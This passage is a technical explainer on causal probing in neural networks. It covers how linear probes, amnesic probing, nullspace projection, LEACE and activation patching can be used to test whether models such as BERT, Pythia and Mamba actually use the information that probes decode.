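The toy case shows how a large drop can mislead. Suppose the activations are the three cues themselves, coded as +1 and −1, and each cue is right 70% of the time. The probe weights them equally, so removing its direction subtracts their average from each. When all three cues agree, which happens in 37% of rounds, every activation becomes zero. The network that acts on the third cue is then right only half the time in those rounds, and its overall accuracy falls from 70% to 54%. This network never computed the majority. Its accuracy falls because the direction that encodes the majority also contains part of the third cue. The accuracy of the network that acts on the majority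 falls from 78.4% to 50%, because its three activations now always sum to zero.

A small drop can be due to the way the experimenter fitted the probe, as Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show for probes that predict a number. When the directions in the activations are uncorrelated, the probe's weight on each one is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the direction's covariance with the target, σ² is its variance, λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights and n is the number of cases. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along a direction that barely varies. Removing that direction would hardly change the activations. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights are 0.45 and 0.01.

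Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, using people's years of birth. They replaced the part of the model's activations for one person that lay along the probe's direction with the corresponding part for another person. If the model uses that direction, its prediction should move towards the second person's decade of birth. The mean squared error was 13.7 with an unpenalised probe, the same as without any intervention, and 7.1 with the penalty that worked best in this test. It was 6.4 with a direction trained specifically to change the output.

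The unpenalised probe decoded the year with the lowest error, though the error was measured on the same cases used to fit the probe. The same pattern appeared in a small transformer that tracks beliefs about a hidden state. That probe was fitted on every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling error can't explain the result.

A probe's direction can also mix information that the network uses with information that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into features from a sparse autoencoder. They then removed groups of features while the model answered "True" or "False". Removing 16 features that ranked highly both for the probe and for their effect on the output changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 such features changed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed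 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

Part of this gap arises because the shared features were selected for their estimated effect on the output. On held-out statements, the figures were closer, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. Still, a feature's weight in the probe poorly predicted its effect on the model's answers.

### Amnesic probing

Removing one direction may leave the variable decodable from others. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore used a method called iterative nullspace projection:

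1. Fit a linear classifier for the property.
2. Project the activations so that this classifier can no longer use them.
3. Fit a new classifier to what remains and repeat.
4. Stop when a new classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Apply the combined projection inside the network and measure its performance on its original task.

They applied the method to BERT's last layer and measured how often the model predicted the right word. The input included that word, so the model was right about 94% of the time before they removed any directions. In one control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives percentages, except for the number of directions.

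| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
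| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that the network contains but doesn't use. Probes detected them well above the baseline, but removing them didn't make word prediction worse. Elazar and colleagues also report a rank correlation of only 0.085 between probe accuracy and the effect of removal. That figure is based on six properties, so it is too uncertain to show that the two are unrelated.

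A second control gave the network the true labels after the removal and retrained its output layer. This should restore performance if the removal destroyed only the property. Word accuracy recovered to 97.3% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information.

The types of error also suggest that BERT used parts of speech. In a version where the model had to predict hidden words from context, removing the 12 labels cut accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the model predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times afterwards. Such mistakes would be expected if the model had lost information about which part of speech fits a gap.

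### Collateral damage

Removing so many directions weakens these results, since BERT has only 768 activations per word in each layer. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments. For grammatical relations, word accuracy was 8.7% after targeted removal and 4.7% after random removal. For the 45 parts of speech, the figures were 14.6% and 4.9%. Random removal did more harm in both cases, so the drops in accuracy after targeted removal were no longer evidence that BERT used either property.

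However, the random control may have changed the activations too much for a fair comparison. In the version with hidden words, which gave the same pattern, the average cosine similarity between the original and altered activations was 0.50 after removing grammatical relations and 0.19 after removing the same number of random directions. The targeted directions probably overlapped more, so removing them changed the activations less.

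Dobrzeniecka and colleagues got clearer results from two methods that remove only one direction per label. Mean projection uses the difference between the average activations for one label and the average for all the others. LEACE uses a formula that provably removes all linear information about the property. In the version with visible words, the methods gave these word accuracies:

| Property removed | Directions | Mean projection | LEACE |
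|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 41 | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 45 | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 12 | 86.9% | 90.2% |

Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at about 94% in every case. These results, each from a single run, support the claim that BERT used all three properties. But removing grammatical relations now lowered accuracy by only 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the original experiment, so most of the original loss probably came from removing other information as well.

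*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes scoring an intervention on completeness (C), how fully it changes the target property, and selectivity (S), how well it preserves other properties. The intervention's reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S). An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but no completeness, so its reliability is zero. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful interventions may be more complete but also do more unintended damage.

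Even a precise intervention can produce activations unlike any the network normally computes. The network may fail for that reason, just as a trained decoder can fail when an experimenter blanks out part of its input. An intervention may also remove information about correlated properties. If nouns tend to appear at certain places in a sentence, removing information about parts of speech may remove some information about position too.

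### Refitting the probe

Many studies still remove only one direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this usually leaves the variable in place. The experiments used small networks trained on tasks with a known hidden state. In the Parity task, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each step whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the Dyck task, it reads brackets and reports how deeply they are nested.

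After removing the probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to the altered activations. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original's. Accuracy stayed at 100% for a transformer trained on Dyck, and went from 98.7% to 98.8% on Parity for a network with the Mamba design, which carries a state forward like a recurrent network.

Removing a probe's direction from a layer can leave the decoded variable in place. Suppose a layer has two activations that store the same binary variable, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first. Removing the probe's direction gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second activation. Performance collapses if the later layers read the first activation and doesn't change if they read the second. The intervention didn't remove y in either case, so neither result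 shows whether the network needs it.

If a network held two perfect copies of a signal, a penalised probe would divide its weight equally between them, and removing the probe's direction would delete both. Real copies usually contain different amounts of noise, so the probe gives more weight to the cleaner one, and removing its direction leaves some of the signal behind. Mean projection avoids this problem by removing the direction along which the class averages differ.

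Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection on two pretrained language models fine-tuned for Parity. The table shows the relative drop, which is the share of its above-chance accuracy that each model lost.

| What Jiang removed | Pythia-160M | Mamba-130M |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's single direction, at the best probe layer | 0.036 | 0.0002 |
| The subspace found by repeated probing | 0.71 | 0.89 |
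| A random subspace of the same size | 0.024 | 0.013 |

The result for the single direction suggested that neither model needed the parity that the probe decoded. Removing the larger subspace eliminated most of both models' performance, while random removal barely reduced it. This is good evidence that the subspace contained something the models needed.

The estimates are rough, since the standard deviations across four fine-tuning runs were 0.35 for Pythia and 0.19 for Mamba. The erasure was also incomplete. Jiang removed up to 256 of the 768 directions, and across both tasks only 4 of 16 runs reached chance. New probes still decoded parity with average accuracies of 54% in Pythia and 64% in Mamba. On Dyck, removing a random subspace from Pythia caused a drop of 0.42, compared with 0.92 for the targeted one, so part of the larger drop was probably due to damage unrelated to the targeted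 information.

### Readable layers and fragile layers

The layer where a probe is most accurate is not necessarily the layer where an intervention harms performance most. Jiang removed the probe direction from one layer at a time in models fine-tuned on Dyck. Layers are numbered from zero, and drops in accuracy are given as fractions of the accuracy above chance.

| Model | Best probe layer | Drop there | Layer with the largest drop | Drop there |
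|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

Probe accuracy was about 99% at the best layer in all three models. The largest drops varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 19 to 23 percentage points, and many of Pythia-160M's layers were almost equally readable. Since Jiang removed only one direction per layer, the drops measure how fragile each layer is to that change, not where the network needs the variable. On Parity, Pythia-160M's best probe layer was also its most fragile, and Mamba-130M had no clearly fragile layer.

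*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that probe accuracy partly matched the effects of interventions in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text. Interventions had their largest effect at layer 5, where the probe was 100% accurate. But the probe was informative throughout layers 0 to 15, so researchers could not have identified layer 5 from probe accuracy alone.

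Activation patching tests whether a layer's activations are enough to determine the output. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs and copies activations from one run into the other. Jiang copied the activations for one position at layer 22 of Mamba-130M and recovered 97.5% of the difference in the score for the right answer on Parity. Removing any single direction at that layer had almost no effect. But patching copies the whole vector, so it doesn't show that the parity decoded by the probe changed the answer.

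### Other pathways and nonlinear traces

A network can also use a variable removed from one layer if it can recover it elsewhere. Elazar and colleagues removed information about 12 parts of speech from each of BERT's first seven layers, one layer at a time. With the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The later layers had made the property linearly decodable again, perhaps from nonlinear traces left after the removal. A small effect from removing a variable at one layer therefore doesn't show that the network never uses it.

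Alternative pathways can also produce false positives. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which patching a subspace changed the output as if it had changed the intended feature, but did so by activating a normally dormant pathway.

Linear erasure can leave nonlinear information in the same layer. In the toy case, subtracting the average of the three cues removes everything that a linear probe fitted by cross-entropy can use. But the activations +1, +1 and −1 become ⅔, ⅔ and −4⁄3, so the cue that disagreed is still identifiable. A nonlinear decoder can therefore recover the majority whenever the cues disagree, and it is right about *z* in 62.6% of rounds overall.

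After Jiang removed 23 directions from the last layer of a small Mamba network, a new linear probe decoded parity correctly only 51.4% of the time, but the network still solved the task as well as before. The network computed its answers from the altered activations, so they must still have contained the parity in a form that the probe missed. Jiang also describes an attempt by Ravfogel and colleagues to erase nonlinear information. Their method blocked one kind of nonlinear decoder but not another.

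### Which results support a claim of use

A large drop in performance after a variable is removed from the activations supports the claim that the network uses it if a new probe can't decode the variable from the altered activations, a random change of the same size does little harm, and restoring the true labels restores performance. The claim then applies to linearly decodable information at that layer, including anything closely correlated with the variable. Barez and colleagues note that amnesic probing depends on being able to remove this information without damaging the rest.

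| After the intervention | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Performance drops, but a new probe succeeds | The network is fragile to this change. It may or may not need the variable. |
| Performance holds, and a new probe succeeds | Nothing about use, because the variable is still available. |
| Performance drops and a new probe fails, but random changes do as much harm | The drop may be general damage. |
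| Performance drops and a new probe fails, while random changes do little harm | The network needed linear information about the variable, or something correlated with it, at this layer. |
| Performance holds, although a new probe fails | The network doesn't need the linear information at this layer. It may use a nonlinear trace or another pathway. |

The evidence is stronger when the experimenter changes the variable's value and correctly predicts the new output, as in the experiment with years of birth. In the toy case, reversing the stored first cue should change the majority network's action whenever the other two cues disagree, which happens in 42% of rounds. The same reversal should never change the action of the network that follows only the third cue.
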